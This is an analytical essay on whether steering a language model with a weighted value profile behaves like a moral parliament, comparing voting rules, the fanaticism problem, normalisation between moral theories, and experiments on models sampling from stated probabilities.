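# Does prompting a language model toward a value profile work like reassigning seats in a moral parliament?

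## Moral parliaments and steerable language models

A moral parliament is a procedure for deciding what to do when moral views conflict. Each view gets seats in proportion to its weight, filled by imagined delegates who act for that view alone. The delegates bargain with one another and then vote. Philosophers proposed the procedure for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. A steerably pluralistic language model can answer faithfully from any permitted perspective a user names. A user who names several perspectives and gives each a weight has written a value profile, which resembles a list of parties and their seats. The question is whether a model given such a profile answers as the corresponding parliament would decide.

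### Deciding under moral uncertainty

People can be uncertain about morality as well as about facts. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare someone who does not know what to wear because it might rain with someone who does not know what to have for dinner because eating meat might be wrong. The second person is morally uncertain, and could remain so even after learning everything about farms and animals. A credence, also called a "degree of belief" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*), is the probability a person gives to a claim. Here the claims are whole moral theories. Someone might have 70% credence in utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, and 30% in a deontological theory, which judges acts by rules and duties and may forbid an act no matter how much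 good it would do.

In decision theory, the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts is to multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, add the results, and choose the act with the highest sum. In a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) doubted that this method also works for uncertainty about morality. Under many moral theories, maximising expected value is not always right. Even theories based only on consequences may have no common scale for comparing value. Bostrom's example is an act that adds 5 units to the world's total happiness but lowers average happiness by 2, as might happen when someone is born who is happy but less happy than average. A person unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness can assign a probability to each theory and still not know how to weigh the gain of 5 against the loss of 2.

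Bostrom sketches an alternative in which each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and vote, and the person acts on the result. If someone gives 90% to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, the parliament would mostly choose selfish acts. But the utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on other issues to win the few that matter most to them, so the person might donate part of their income to research on existential risks while otherwise living for themselves. Bostrom considered this metaphor roughly right, though not literally correct and somewhat underspecified.

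Newberry and Ord define an option as appropriate for a person if and only if that person's parliament endorses it. Each moral theory first receives delegates, in the simplest case one for each percentage point of the person's credence in it. The delegates then negotiate before they vote. They may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree on a compromise. Because the voting method can vary, Newberry and Ord describe the moral parliament as a family of procedures, though they favour one voting rule.

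In the worked example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, and she divides her credence among four views.

| View | Seats | Dinners it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only human welfare counts | 40 | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs count, clams hardly at all | 30 | Linguine |
| Animal Welfare: all animals count | 10 | Lentil curry |
| No Pork: eating pork is always forbidden | 20 | Linguine, lentil curry |

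The largest bloc wants the pork pie, but views holding 50 of the 100 seats permit the linguine, more than permit any other dish. Only 30 seats' worth of views permit the curry, yet Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on it. Sixty delegates object strongly to pork and ten to clams, but none object strongly to lentils, and the Human Welfare delegates would lose only a little of Kira's pleasure by accepting the curry. Their conclusion is a judgement about how the talks would go, not a derivation, since the example gives no figures for how much each view has at stake. The example does show why the negotiation matters, since no simple count of the seats in the table produces the curry.

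### Steering a model with a prompt

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next fragment. It writes by repeatedly choosing a fragment and adding it to the text. The prompt is the text it starts from. The prompt conditions the model, meaning that every later probability depends on it, so the same question can get a different answer after an instruction to reason as a strict Kantian. Changing the prompt does not change the network's parameters.

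A prompt can state a value profile in words and numbers. In one experiment in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), the prompt describes the model as a moral evaluator with a profile of 60 values, each with an importance score from 0 to 1, and asks it to judge by that profile whether someone's behaviour in a dilemma was acceptable. These scores are not yet seat shares, because several values can score 1 at once, whereas a party can gain seats only if another loses them.

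Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined steerable pluralism in *Position*, a paper that proposed a research agenda for pluralism in AI, and later work uses their definition. It involves a model M, a query x and an attribute a from a set A of attributes that the model should be able to reflect. An attribute can be a value, a philosophical or political school, or a group of people with a shared culture. M is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for any x and any a in A, the response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a, meaning that it is consistent with a or follows from it. Someone has to decide which attributes belong in A, and Sorensen and colleagues expect developers to leave some out, such as hate speech.

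The same paper separates this property from two others. A model has Overton pluralism if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question. It has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) apply all three to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton answer covers broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. A distributional model gives those answers in the same ratio as residents do, say 50:30:20. A steerable model told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility explains that priority and follows it coherently. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a change in the answer is weak evidence of successful steering, because a model can respond to a label with a stereotype.

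Of these, steerable pluralism is the closest to a parliament, which takes in several views and produces one decision. An Overton answer would leave the decision to the reader, and a distributional model's decision would vary from one run to the next. But Sorensen and colleagues allow *a* to be a set of attributes without giving a rule for what counts as faithful when those attributes conflict, and a parliament exists to resolve such conflicts. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) goes some way towards such a rule by conditioning the model on a collection of values, each paired with an intensity, which has the form of a weighted profile. However, intensity measures how strongly a text expresses a value, and an essay can express liberty and equality strongly at the same time, while a vote on a tax bill has to go one way.

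### The comparison as a testable claim

We can represent a value profile as a list of weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ), one for each moral view, that sum to 1. Let P(x, w) be the decision that a fully specified parliament with those seat shares reaches on question x, and let M(x, w) be the model's answer with w in its prompt. If prompting works like reassigning seats, then M(x, w) = P(x, w), and when the user changes w to w′, the model's answer changes from P(x, w) to P(x, w′).

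Sometimes that means the model's answer should not change. Suppose a user enters Kira's profile and then shifts ten points from Human Welfare to Animal Welfare. The parliament would presumably choose curry both times. A model that adopts the view with the most weight would choose pork pie the first time and then face a tie between two views at 30 points each. A model that adds up permissions would choose linguine both times. Both models use the weights, but neither behaves like the parliament.

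The claim also combines several properties, and a model could have some of them without the rest. The simplest is proportional weight, which means that across many decisions, a view's influence should grow in proportion to its share of seats. *Where Paths Split* (2026) compares user-chosen weights for utilitarianism and deontology with the tendency measured in the model's output, although it steers the model by editing its internal states rather than by prompting.

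Sensitivity to context means that the same profile can favour different views on different questions. In a parliament, the seats stay fixed, but delegates press hard when the stakes are high according to their view and give way elsewhere. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) instead changes the weights with the context. In its example, a firefighting robot can save either a store of scarce insulin in the left-hand room or an unconscious patient in the right-hand one. Credence starts at 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. The robot has little time or computing power to predict how many lives the insulin would save, so Szabo and Modgil multiply utilitarianism's weight by 0.1 when assessing the left-hand room. This gives weights of 0.06 and 0.4, or about 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling. The weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4 for the right-hand room, where the consequences are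 plain.

Weights that differ from option to option can produce results that no parliament would, even if it is reasonable to trust a theory less where it is hard to apply. In another version of the case, two varieties of utilitarianism both prefer the left-hand room, one by 1 to 0 and the other by 4 to 3. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for the left-hand room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, the weighted scores are 2.2 and 2.61, so the robot goes right, although every delegate in a parliament would have voted to go left. Szabo and Modgil defend the outcome as a relative of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. A model whose answers shift with circumstances may therefore be doing something sensible without working like a parliament.

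The other three properties concern how the delegates interact. Bargaining is the search for a deal on a single question, like Kira's curry. Vote trading links separate questions, as when Bostrom's utilitarians concede most of a person's life in return for some of the income. It requires at least two issues, so a prompt that poses a single dilemma leaves nothing to trade. Deliberation is the exchange of reasons, which can change how a delegate sees the options, whereas a delegate who bargains settles for less but still wants the same things. A model could give each view its proper weight by some internal averaging without bargaining, trading votes or deliberating.

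### What the seats stand for

The weights in a profile can represent a person's credences, a user's priorities or the sizes of groups of people. Authors often mix these meanings. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) proposes that an AI agent simulate a parliament with 40% of its delegates for utilitarianism, 30% for Kantianism and 30% for virtue ethics, based on how likely people think each theory is to be true. The same passage also describes the members as stakeholders with different values. Szabo and Modgil mostly treat a credence as the proportion of a population that endorses a theory, but mention in a footnote that it can also be one person's confidence in the theory.

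The arithmetic is the same for credences, priorities and group shares, but each is justified differently. Credences should depend on arguments, so someone who meets a good objection to Kantianism ought to lower their credence in it. Priorities don't need that support. If a user wants honesty to count for twice as much as kindness in the advice they get, the profile is correct because that is what they want. Group shares are justified by a headcount and a political principle, usually that equal numbers deserve an equal say, so a group doesn't lose seats because someone makes a clever argument against its view.

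The standard for a faithful answer also changes with groups, because a model has to represent each group correctly as well as match the overall total. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, one of which chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' views matches the overall 50:50 split exactly but misrepresents both groups.

### How much of this anyone has tested

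The comparison draws on two literatures that mostly developed apart. Newberry and Ord wrote about how a person should decide, without considering language models, and Sorensen and colleagues defined steerability without using a parliament. A few authors have tried to join the two. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, designed a system in which each moral theory has its own models to draft answers, revise the other theories' drafts and score the results. The system weights each theory's scores by credence. They tested only the scoring, where their method reduced the error measure by 57.3% compared with a simpler prompt. Szabo and Modgil's work is formal and involves no language model.

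No published test of the full claim has turned up. The closest is an exploratory forum post from 2026, *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi*, in which six ethical delegates amended a 37-clause set of principles for an AI. According to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, five of the delegates were Kantian, consequentialist, contractualist, virtue-ethical and Kyoto School. The sixth represented the "cosmic host", Bostrom's term for hypothetical advanced civilisations whose norms a superintelligence might have reason to respect. The post merged the amendments into two documents, one giving the cosmic view 10% credence and the other 90%. It then put each document in the prompts of several models and ran 30 scenarios, mostly three times each.

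The models responded unevenly. With no document, Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic option in 18% of scenarios; the 90% document raised that to 35%, and the 10% document lowered it by 15 points. Under the 90% document, Claude Opus 4.6 moved up by 3 points and GPT-5.1 moved slightly away from the cosmic option. The experiment didn't test what a parliament would have decided in the 30 scenarios, and the delegates had finished their work before the tested models saw any of it. There is therefore no parliamentary result to compare with the 35%, though it looks low given that a bloc with nine tenths of the seats would win almost any vote. The 90% document also kept protections for human welfare and a strict priority on preventing severe suffering, which pulled some answers away from the cosmic option.

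Training may explain part of the resistance. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) links the later stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, to a loss of steerability through the prompt. It also finds that a small amount of further training on a different kind of question restores much of that steerability.

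## Choosing the voting rule that a change of seats is tested against

To check a model's answer M(x, w) against the parliament's decision P(x, w), a tester needs to know the parliament's voting rule as well as its seat shares. Two parliaments with the same parties and the same seats can reach opposite decisions if one counts votes and the other adds up scores. The forum post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reproduces a comment in which Bostrom concedes that the original sketch is imprecise and under-determined, with no rule for setting the agenda and no full account of which threats to forbid.

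If a prompt gives weights without a rule, the model has to supply the rule itself. *MET* (2026), which studies moral reasoning in several languages, makes this choice explicit in a prompt that describes a situation and asks the model to select from five ways to handle moral uncertainty. These include reasoning within the single most defensible theory, taking the most probable answer, maximising expected value and choosing the least harmful outcome. The methods can lead to different decisions from the same weights, and none of the five involves negotiation between delegates.

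### Rival rules as kinds of parliament

Philosophers put forward several such rules as complete answers to moral uncertainty. Newberry and Ord recast three of them as parliaments with different procedures.

Under My Favourite Theory, a person follows whichever moral theory they have most credence in. This is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. The result depends on how finely the person divides the theories. Suppose they have 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, but split the utilitarian share equally among ten variants. Each variant then has 9%, and egoism becomes the largest party. The same problem arises with a value profile. If a user splits the weight of one utilitarian entry among ten similar ones, the values barely change, but a model that follows the largest entry would switch from utilitarianism to egoism.

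Under My Favourite Option, a person chooses the option most likely to be permissible. This corresponds to approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option their theory permits, without deals or tactical voting. Splitting a theory into variants makes no difference, because the variants' votes still add up. However, the rule doesn't account for stakes, since a minor breach and an atrocity both count as impermissible.

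Maximising expected choiceworthiness means choosing the option with the highest sum of scores across theories, with each score weighted by credence in the theory. Szabo and Modgil describe this as the standard approach in the literature. In parliamentary terms it is range voting, in which each delegate scores every option and the highest total wins, again without deals or tactics. Newberry and Ord point out that a parliament could require honest scores on some common scale, or could make every delegate give 0 to the worst option and 1 to the best. These two versions can produce different winners.

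Under plurality voting, each delegate has one vote and the option with the most votes wins, so a party with more than half the seats can ignore everyone else. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, under which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Every vote then changes the odds, which gives even a large majority a reason to offer small parties something they can accept. But the lottery might pick an option that almost everyone rejects. To remove this risk, Newberry and Ord borrow an idea from Bostrom's original sketch, in which the delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Real delegates would eventually notice this, but because the parliament is imaginary, we can assume that its delegates never do.

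### Kira's dinner under each rule

Kira's parliament has 40 delegates for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. The voting rules give different answers about what she should eat.

| Rule | Parliamentary form | Dinner |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | The largest party decides | Pork pie |
| My Favourite Option | Approval voting | Linguine |
| Plurality, no deals | One vote each, most votes wins | Pork pie or linguine |
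| Expected choiceworthiness | Range voting | Probably curry |
| Newberry and Ord's proposal | Negotiation, then proportional chances voting | Probably curry |

Under plurality voting, the result depends on how No Pork's delegates vote, because No Pork permits both the linguine and the curry and each delegate has only one vote. Pork pie has 40 votes, linguine starts with 30 and curry with 10. If more than ten No Pork delegates choose linguine, linguine wins. If fewer than ten do, pork pie wins, although 60 delegates think it is wrong to eat it.

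Under proportional chances voting, pork pie would have a 40% chance of winning if nobody made a deal, which gives its opponents a strong reason to negotiate for the curry.

Range voting needs scores, which the example lacks, though Newberry and Ord think it would plausibly favour the curry too. With the pork pie ruled out, the result depends on how much the clams matter. Suppose Kira would enjoy the linguine slightly more than the curry, so Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare both score it 1 point higher. No Pork scores the two dishes equally, and Animal Welfare scores the curry c points higher. The linguine gains 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 from the first two parties and the curry gains 0.1c from Animal Welfare, so the curry wins only if c is greater than 7. In that case, a model that answers "lentil curry" might be imitating a negotiation or adding up scores, and we can't tell which from its answer.

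### One example at every weight

A smaller example separates the rules better. Two theories score three options from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 10 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Theory 2 | 0 | 10 | 4.5 |

Let w be Theory 1's seat share. The parliament must choose exactly one of A, B and C. A response curve plots a view's influence on the output against its assigned weight. Here we can measure Theory 1's influence as the score it gives the outcome divided by 10, which is 0 for B, 0.65 for C and 1 for A.

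Under plurality voting without deals, B wins when w is below 50% and A wins when w is above 50%, so the response curve is a single step from 0 to 1. C never receives a vote. Rule by the largest party gives the same result, and so does approval voting if each theory permits only its favourite option.

Under proportional chances voting without deals, the parliament picks A with probability w and B otherwise. Averaged over many runs, Theory 1's influence equals w, so the curve is a straight diagonal. The theories never compromise, and a tester who ran each prompt only once would not see the proportionality.

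Under range voting, A totals 10w, B totals 10(1 − w) and C totals 6.5w + 4.5(1 − w), or 4.5 + 2w. C overtakes B at w = 5.5/12, about 46%, and A overtakes C at w = 4.5/8, about 56%. The curve has two steps, and C wins in the narrow band between them.

Negotiation requires a disagreement point, the outcome that follows if the delegates reach no deal. A commenter on the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* post suggested using a lottery over each theory's top option, weighted by credence. That lottery is worth 10w to Theory 1's delegates and 10(1 − w) to Theory 2's. Theory 1's delegates do better with C than with the lottery when w is below 65%, and Theory 2's do when w is above 55%. Both sides therefore gain if everyone votes for C when w is between 55% and 65%.

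If the lottery decides, the response curve follows the diagonal except for a flat stretch at 0.65 between weights of 55% and 65%. If plurality secretly decides, as Newberry and Ord propose, B wins until Theory 1's weight reaches 50%, A wins from 50% to 55%, C from 55% to 65%, and A again after that. Raising Theory 1's weight from 52% to 60% then lowers its influence from 1 to 0.65. At 52%, Theory 2's delegates turn down C, which is worth 4.5 to them, because they expect 4.8 from the lottery. The lottery never takes place and A wins, so they get 0.

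This dip appears only if each party has to switch its votes as a bloc. Delegates who believe in the lottery could also trade a few votes at a time. Suppose, in a parliament of 100, three of Theory 1's delegates switch from A to C in return for two of Theory 2's switching from B to C. Theory 1's expected score changes by (2 × 6.5 − 3 × 3.5)/100 and Theory 2's by (3 × 4.5 − 2 × 5.5)/100. Both changes equal +0.025, whatever the seat shares, so the parties should repeat the swap until one of them runs out of votes. C then has the most votes at every w between 30% and 80%. Newberry and Ord's description of the negotiations allows either kind of deal, so even their preferred rule doesn't yet determine a prediction.

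| Theory 1's share | 20% | 40% | 48% | 52% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, no deals | B | B | B | A | A | A | A |
| Proportional chances, no deals (chance of A) | 20% | 40% | 48% | 52% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Range voting | B | B | C | C | A | A | A |
| Bloc deals, then plurality | B | B | B | A | C | A | A |
| Small swaps, then plurality | B | C | C | C | C | C | A |

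Testing at weights of 20% and 90% would be almost useless for identifying the voting rule, because every rule except the lottery gives the same answers there. The useful weights are near the middle. A model that chooses C at 48% and A at 60% fits range voting, while one that chooses B at 48% and C at 60% fits bloc deals.

It also matters that C is better for one theory than for the other, because a symmetrical compromise can't show which of several procedures a model resembles. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) use a compromise worth 0.7 to both theories, where each theory's favourite is worth 1 to it and 0 to its rival. Under a formula from bargaining theory, the compromise wins at any credence between 0.3 and 0.7. Range voting gives the same band, since the compromise totals 0.7 at every credence. Bloc deals also give this band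 when the lottery is the disagreement point.

Newberry and Ord argue that expected choiceworthiness tends to favour extreme options and that a parliament is better at finding compromises. In this example, range voting selects C at some weight only if C's two scores add up to more than 10, and they add up to 11. If Theory 1 scored C at 5 instead of 6.5, C would never win. Bloc deals would also fail, because Theory 1's delegates would accept C only if they held less than 50% of the seats, and Theory 2's only if Theory 1 held more than 55%. Small swaps also need a total above 10. To find compromises that range voting would miss, a parliament needs something more, such as a worse disagreement point or delegates who dislike gambling. Newberry and Ord claim only that some versions of the parliament have this advantage, and the version with a lottery and delegates who maximise expected scores isn't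 one of them.

### What a linear benchmark rewards

Sorensen and colleagues propose a kind of test, the trade-off steerable benchmark, in which the user steers a model towards a way of weighing several objectives. Each objective o₁, …, oₙ assigns the model a number, such as how well its answers do according to one moral view. A trade-off function f combines these numbers into one. A simple choice is the linear function

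f = w₁·o₁ + … + wₙ·oₙ.

Let F be the set of trade-off functions that users might want, and let M_f be the model when steered to f. The model is steerable to F if, for every f and f′ in F,

f(M_f) ≥ f(M_f′).

When the user asks for a certain weighting, the model's output must score at least as high under that weighting as the output it gives when the user asks for any other.

If f is linear, choosing the answer with the highest f is range voting. Suppose wᵢ is a view's seat share and oᵢ is its score for an answer, so that f is the sum of wᵢoᵢ over all views. In a parliament of N delegates, wᵢN of them report the score oᵢ, and the answer's total is N times f. N is the same for every answer, so the answer with the highest f wins. Delegates do not bargain or trade votes. Sorensen and colleagues define objectives for a whole model rather than a single answer, but if each objective is an average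 over many questions, the best model is still the one that maximises the weighted sum on each question.

The steerability condition is weaker than it looks, because it compares a model's steered versions only with each other. A model that chooses C at every weight passes, since all its steered versions score the same. A model that follows plurality voting also passes, by choosing whichever of A and B has the higher weighted sum. It never chooses C, so the comparison never includes C.

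Sorensen and colleagues also suggest an overall score, which is the sum of f(M_f) across all the functions in F. This score does separate these models. With weights of 30%, 50% and 70% for Theory 1, the model that always chooses C scores 5.1 + 5.5 + 5.9 = 16.5. Plurality voting scores 7 + 5 + 7 = 19, and range voting scores 7 + 5.5 + 7 = 19.5.

A faithful simulation of a negotiating parliament would fail the condition. At 60%, delegates who make bloc deals choose C, which scores 5.7 on the 60% weighted sum. At 70% they choose A, which scores 6 on that same sum. So the model steered to 70% does better on the 60% function than the model steered to 60%. A linear benchmark would count this as a steering error, even though the model did what the parliament would do.

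### Small parties with enormous stakes

Range voting lets a small party win by reporting very large scores. This can produce fanaticism, where a theory with very low credence determines the decision because it assigns such high stakes. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with another version of the firefighting robot, which has time for only one room. An open room on the right contains a collapsed person. Four people live behind a closed door on the left, with a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which favours the left room because the expected number of lives saved there is two. It has 1% credence in a deontological theory that requires it to save a person in plain danger.

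| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Weighted sum | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, even though it has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which favors the other option. With these scores, it would follow utilitarianism only if its credence in deontology were below 1 in 9,001, or about 0.011%. Deontology's response curve jumps to its maximum at that point and stays flat above it. A tester seeing this curve might conclude that the model was ignoring the weights, even though it was applying the weighted sum correctly.

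Szabo and colleagues call a group of theories dominant if using that group alone gives the same ranking of actions as using all the theories, but using only the remaining theories gives a different one. A method is k-fanatical if, for any set of theories and any actions, it is possible to add a dominant group with a total credence of at most k. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k above zero.

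Szabo and colleagues also offer two alternatives. A trimmed mean drops the theories that give an action its most extreme scores, up to a credence of k at each end, and then takes the weighted sum of the rest. It resists fanaticism from groups of theories with a combined credence of k or less. A weighted median resists fanaticism altogether, but any theory with more than half the credence then determines the result, however high the stakes are according to the others. They suspect that moderate trimming is best.

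In a parliament, a party can't gain seats by caring more about the outcome. Plurality voting sends the robot left, and proportional chances voting gives the right room only a 1% chance. But when there is one decision with two options, a parliament can give too little weight to high stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism, who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. They think it might well be appropriate for this person to avoid meat. Under plurality voting, the 60 delegates who favor eating meat win anyway, and there is no third option to compromise on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are also unsure whether fanaticism is objectionable, or whether a reasonable theory could avoid it.

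Newberry and Ord accept another drawback of avoiding fanaticism, which is that a parliament's choices can form a cycle. Suppose three theories have a third of the seats each. One ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. In separate votes on each pair, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time by two to one. Range voting can't produce such a cycle as long as each option keeps the same scores from one vote to the next. A parliament that decides by majority can therefore show the same pattern of preferences that testers may take for incoherence in a model.

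### Comparing scores between theories

The robot's weighted sums make sense only if a point of utilitarian score is worth the same as a point of deontological score. Bostrom's example of total and average happiness shows how hard that is to establish, even for two similar theories. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons.

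The choice of units can change which option wins in the three-option example. Suppose we double all of Theory 2's scores, to 0, 20 and 9. Its delegates rank the options as before, and C is still 45% as good as B. But under range voting, the band in which C wins moves from 46–56% to about 63–72%. The band for bloc deals stays at 55–65%, because Theory 2's delegates compare C with a lottery scored in the same units. The parliament avoids the problem because it never compares one theory's points with another's.

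One remedy is to put the theories on a common scale before adding up their scores. Range normalisation gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. Variance normalisation gives every theory's scores the same spread around their average, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer it as the best way to give theories an equal say. Either method would undo the doubling. However, the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, whose author worked with them on the problem, says that the work had in a certain sense failed. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* finds apparently fatal flaws in the general methods and looks instead for groups of theories that share enough principles to be compared with one another.

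Normalising within a single question can also make the answer depend on options that neither theory favours. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a grant-maker is choosing between cash transfers, leaflets promoting veganism, and the eradication of a disease. A version of utilitarianism that counts all species scores them 10, 20 and 15, and a version that counts only humans scores them 10, 0 and 9. With equal credences and range normalisation, the disease project wins. Now add migraine research that involves injecting rats with random chemicals, which the two theories score at −50 and 0. Neither theory ranks it above any of the others, but it widens the all-species range from 10 points to 70, so the differences between the other three projects on that theory shrink after normalisation. Cash transfers now beat the disease project by 1.857 to 1.829.

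Adding a silly option to a multiple-choice question could change the correct answer in the same way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend normalising over all the decisions a person might face, which largely avoids this effect but requires scores for far more options than any prompt would list.

Sorensen and colleagues note that many value pluralists consider values incommensurable, meaning that no amount of one can be traded off against another, and say that trade-off steerable benchmarks are incompatible with that view. This is right about the linear function, because its weights and scores determine how much of one value makes up for the loss of another. It is less clearly right about the other rules. Selecting a single objective, which Sorensen and colleagues themselves count as a trade-off function, requires no exchange rate between values, and plurality voting needs only each delegate's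 first choice.

A negotiating parliament also needs no exchange rate between theories, but each delegate must be able to compare a proposed deal with the disagreement point. A delegate whose theory contains incommensurable values might be unable to say whether C is better or worse than a 45% chance of B. Such theories cause more trouble for expected choiceworthiness. Newberry and Ord mention the objection that even a tiny credence in a theory on which most options are incomparable could leave the weighted sum undefined for every decision. In a parliament, that theory's few delegates could abstain, and the others would still reach a decision.

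## Giving a model the weights

Before comparing M(x, w) with P(x, w), a tester has to give the model the weights w. The tester can write them all into one prompt, use a program to pick one view for each run, have the model score the possible answers and use a formula to choose among them, or give each view its own model. Each method resembles a different parliamentary procedure, so anyone who picks a method may also be picking a voting rule without noticing.

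### All the weights in one prompt

*Where Paths Split* tests activation steering, which edits a model's internal states, against a baseline prompt that gives deontology and utilitarianism a percentage weight each. The prompt asks whether a narrator's behaviour is acceptable and tells the model to settle close cases in favour of the framework with the higher weight. The model must then give a one-sentence reason from one of the two frameworks, without mentioning the weights. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* also puts numbers in its prompt, in this case 60 scores. *VALUEFLOW* uses words instead of numbers. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a prompt that asks for the answer that "strongly demonstrates care".

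Giving a model the weights is like having a parliament with one member who holds a mix of views. This method needs the fewest calls, one per question, but we can't see how the model combines the views. "Utilitarianism 70%, deontology 30%" could mean adding up weighted scores, following the view with the larger weight, or following deontology on three questions in ten. The tie-break in *Where Paths Split* supplies part of a rule, but it favours the larger view when the weighing is close, even though that view already counts for more in the weighing. The required one-sentence reason also leaves no room for a verdict that rests on both frameworks.

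### One perspective per run

Alternatively, a program can draw one view with probability equal to its weight and prompt the model with that view alone. This is proportional chances voting without negotiation, and it requires one model call per answer.

Suppose the profile is 70% utilitarianism and 30% deontology, and the two views disagree about a dilemma. Over 100 runs, the program draws utilitarianism about 70 times. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6, so any count from 61 to 79 would be unsurprising. If the model follows the drawn view faithfully, each answer follows one view entirely. A model that has both weights in its prompt and adds up the scores would give the same verdict all 100 times.

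A tester can easily see that difference by repeating one dilemma, but may miss it in the totals for 100 different ones. Suppose the views disagree on all 100, and the model with the mixed prompt sides with deontology on the 30 where deontology has most at stake. Its total is 70:30, and the program's is about the same, but the program's deontological verdicts are spread randomly across the 100. The two methods would agree on about 58 dilemmas (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58) and differ on about 42. The program would side with deontology on only about 9 of the 30 where deontology has most at stake.

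The lottery also never produces a compromise, as the earlier example with options A, B and C showed. Its advice can also be inconsistent. If a user asks five related questions and the program makes a new draw each time, the chance that all five answers come from the same view is 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or about 17%. One draw per conversation would make the advice consistent, but then all of that user's advice would come from a single view.

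### Asking the model to make the draw

Telling the model to answer one way 70% of the time and the other way 30% of the time would be simpler. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave gpt-4o this kind of instruction in 200 separate calls, and it chose the 70% option every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to the other option, so the weights affected the output as they would under plurality voting. When they asked the model to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30.

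Making word choice more random doesn't solve this. A model gives each possible next fragment of text a score, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. The ratio of two fragments' probabilities is e^(gap/T), where gap is the difference between their scores and T is the temperature. A 70:30 split requires gap/T = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. On some tasks Jang and colleagues measured a gap of more than 14, which would require a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

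Rewording the prompt helped little. Jang and colleagues measured error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a model should choose an option 70% of the time but always chooses it, the error is 0.30. Across five tasks, eight kinds of prompt that asked for one answer per call had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52. Asking for a list of answers or a set of probabilities in one call reduced the error to 0.03.

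Other models varied in how often they gave their most common answer. On a 70/30 target, the rate was 77% of calls for GPT-5.4, 83% for Llama 3.3 70B, 99% for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.4 looks close to the target, but on a 50/30/20 target it gave one answer in 94.5% of calls. A model that roughly matches the weights for two views may therefore fail to match them for three.

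*String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random string before reasoning and answering, so that it can use the string to pick an answer at random. Jang and colleagues tried something similar with a random number, and the average error stayed at 0.48. On the 70/30 task, the model matched its numbers to the right answers every time, but the numbers were hardly random. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, gpt-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls.

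Training works better. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, studied a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which gave heads a probability of 0.678 when told to toss a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads. The best method without training removed only 19% of the model's error. Arabi and colleagues then trained it on groups of its own answers, giving each answer x the reward

2(q(x) − p(x)),

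where q(x) is the target probability and p(x) is the share of the other answers in the group that are also x. With a 70/30 target, if all the others are A, another A earns 2(0.7 − 1) = −0.6 and a lone B earns 2(0.3 − 0) = +0.6. After one to three hours of training on a graphics processor, the probability of heads fell to 0.041. That is still eight times too high, but far closer.

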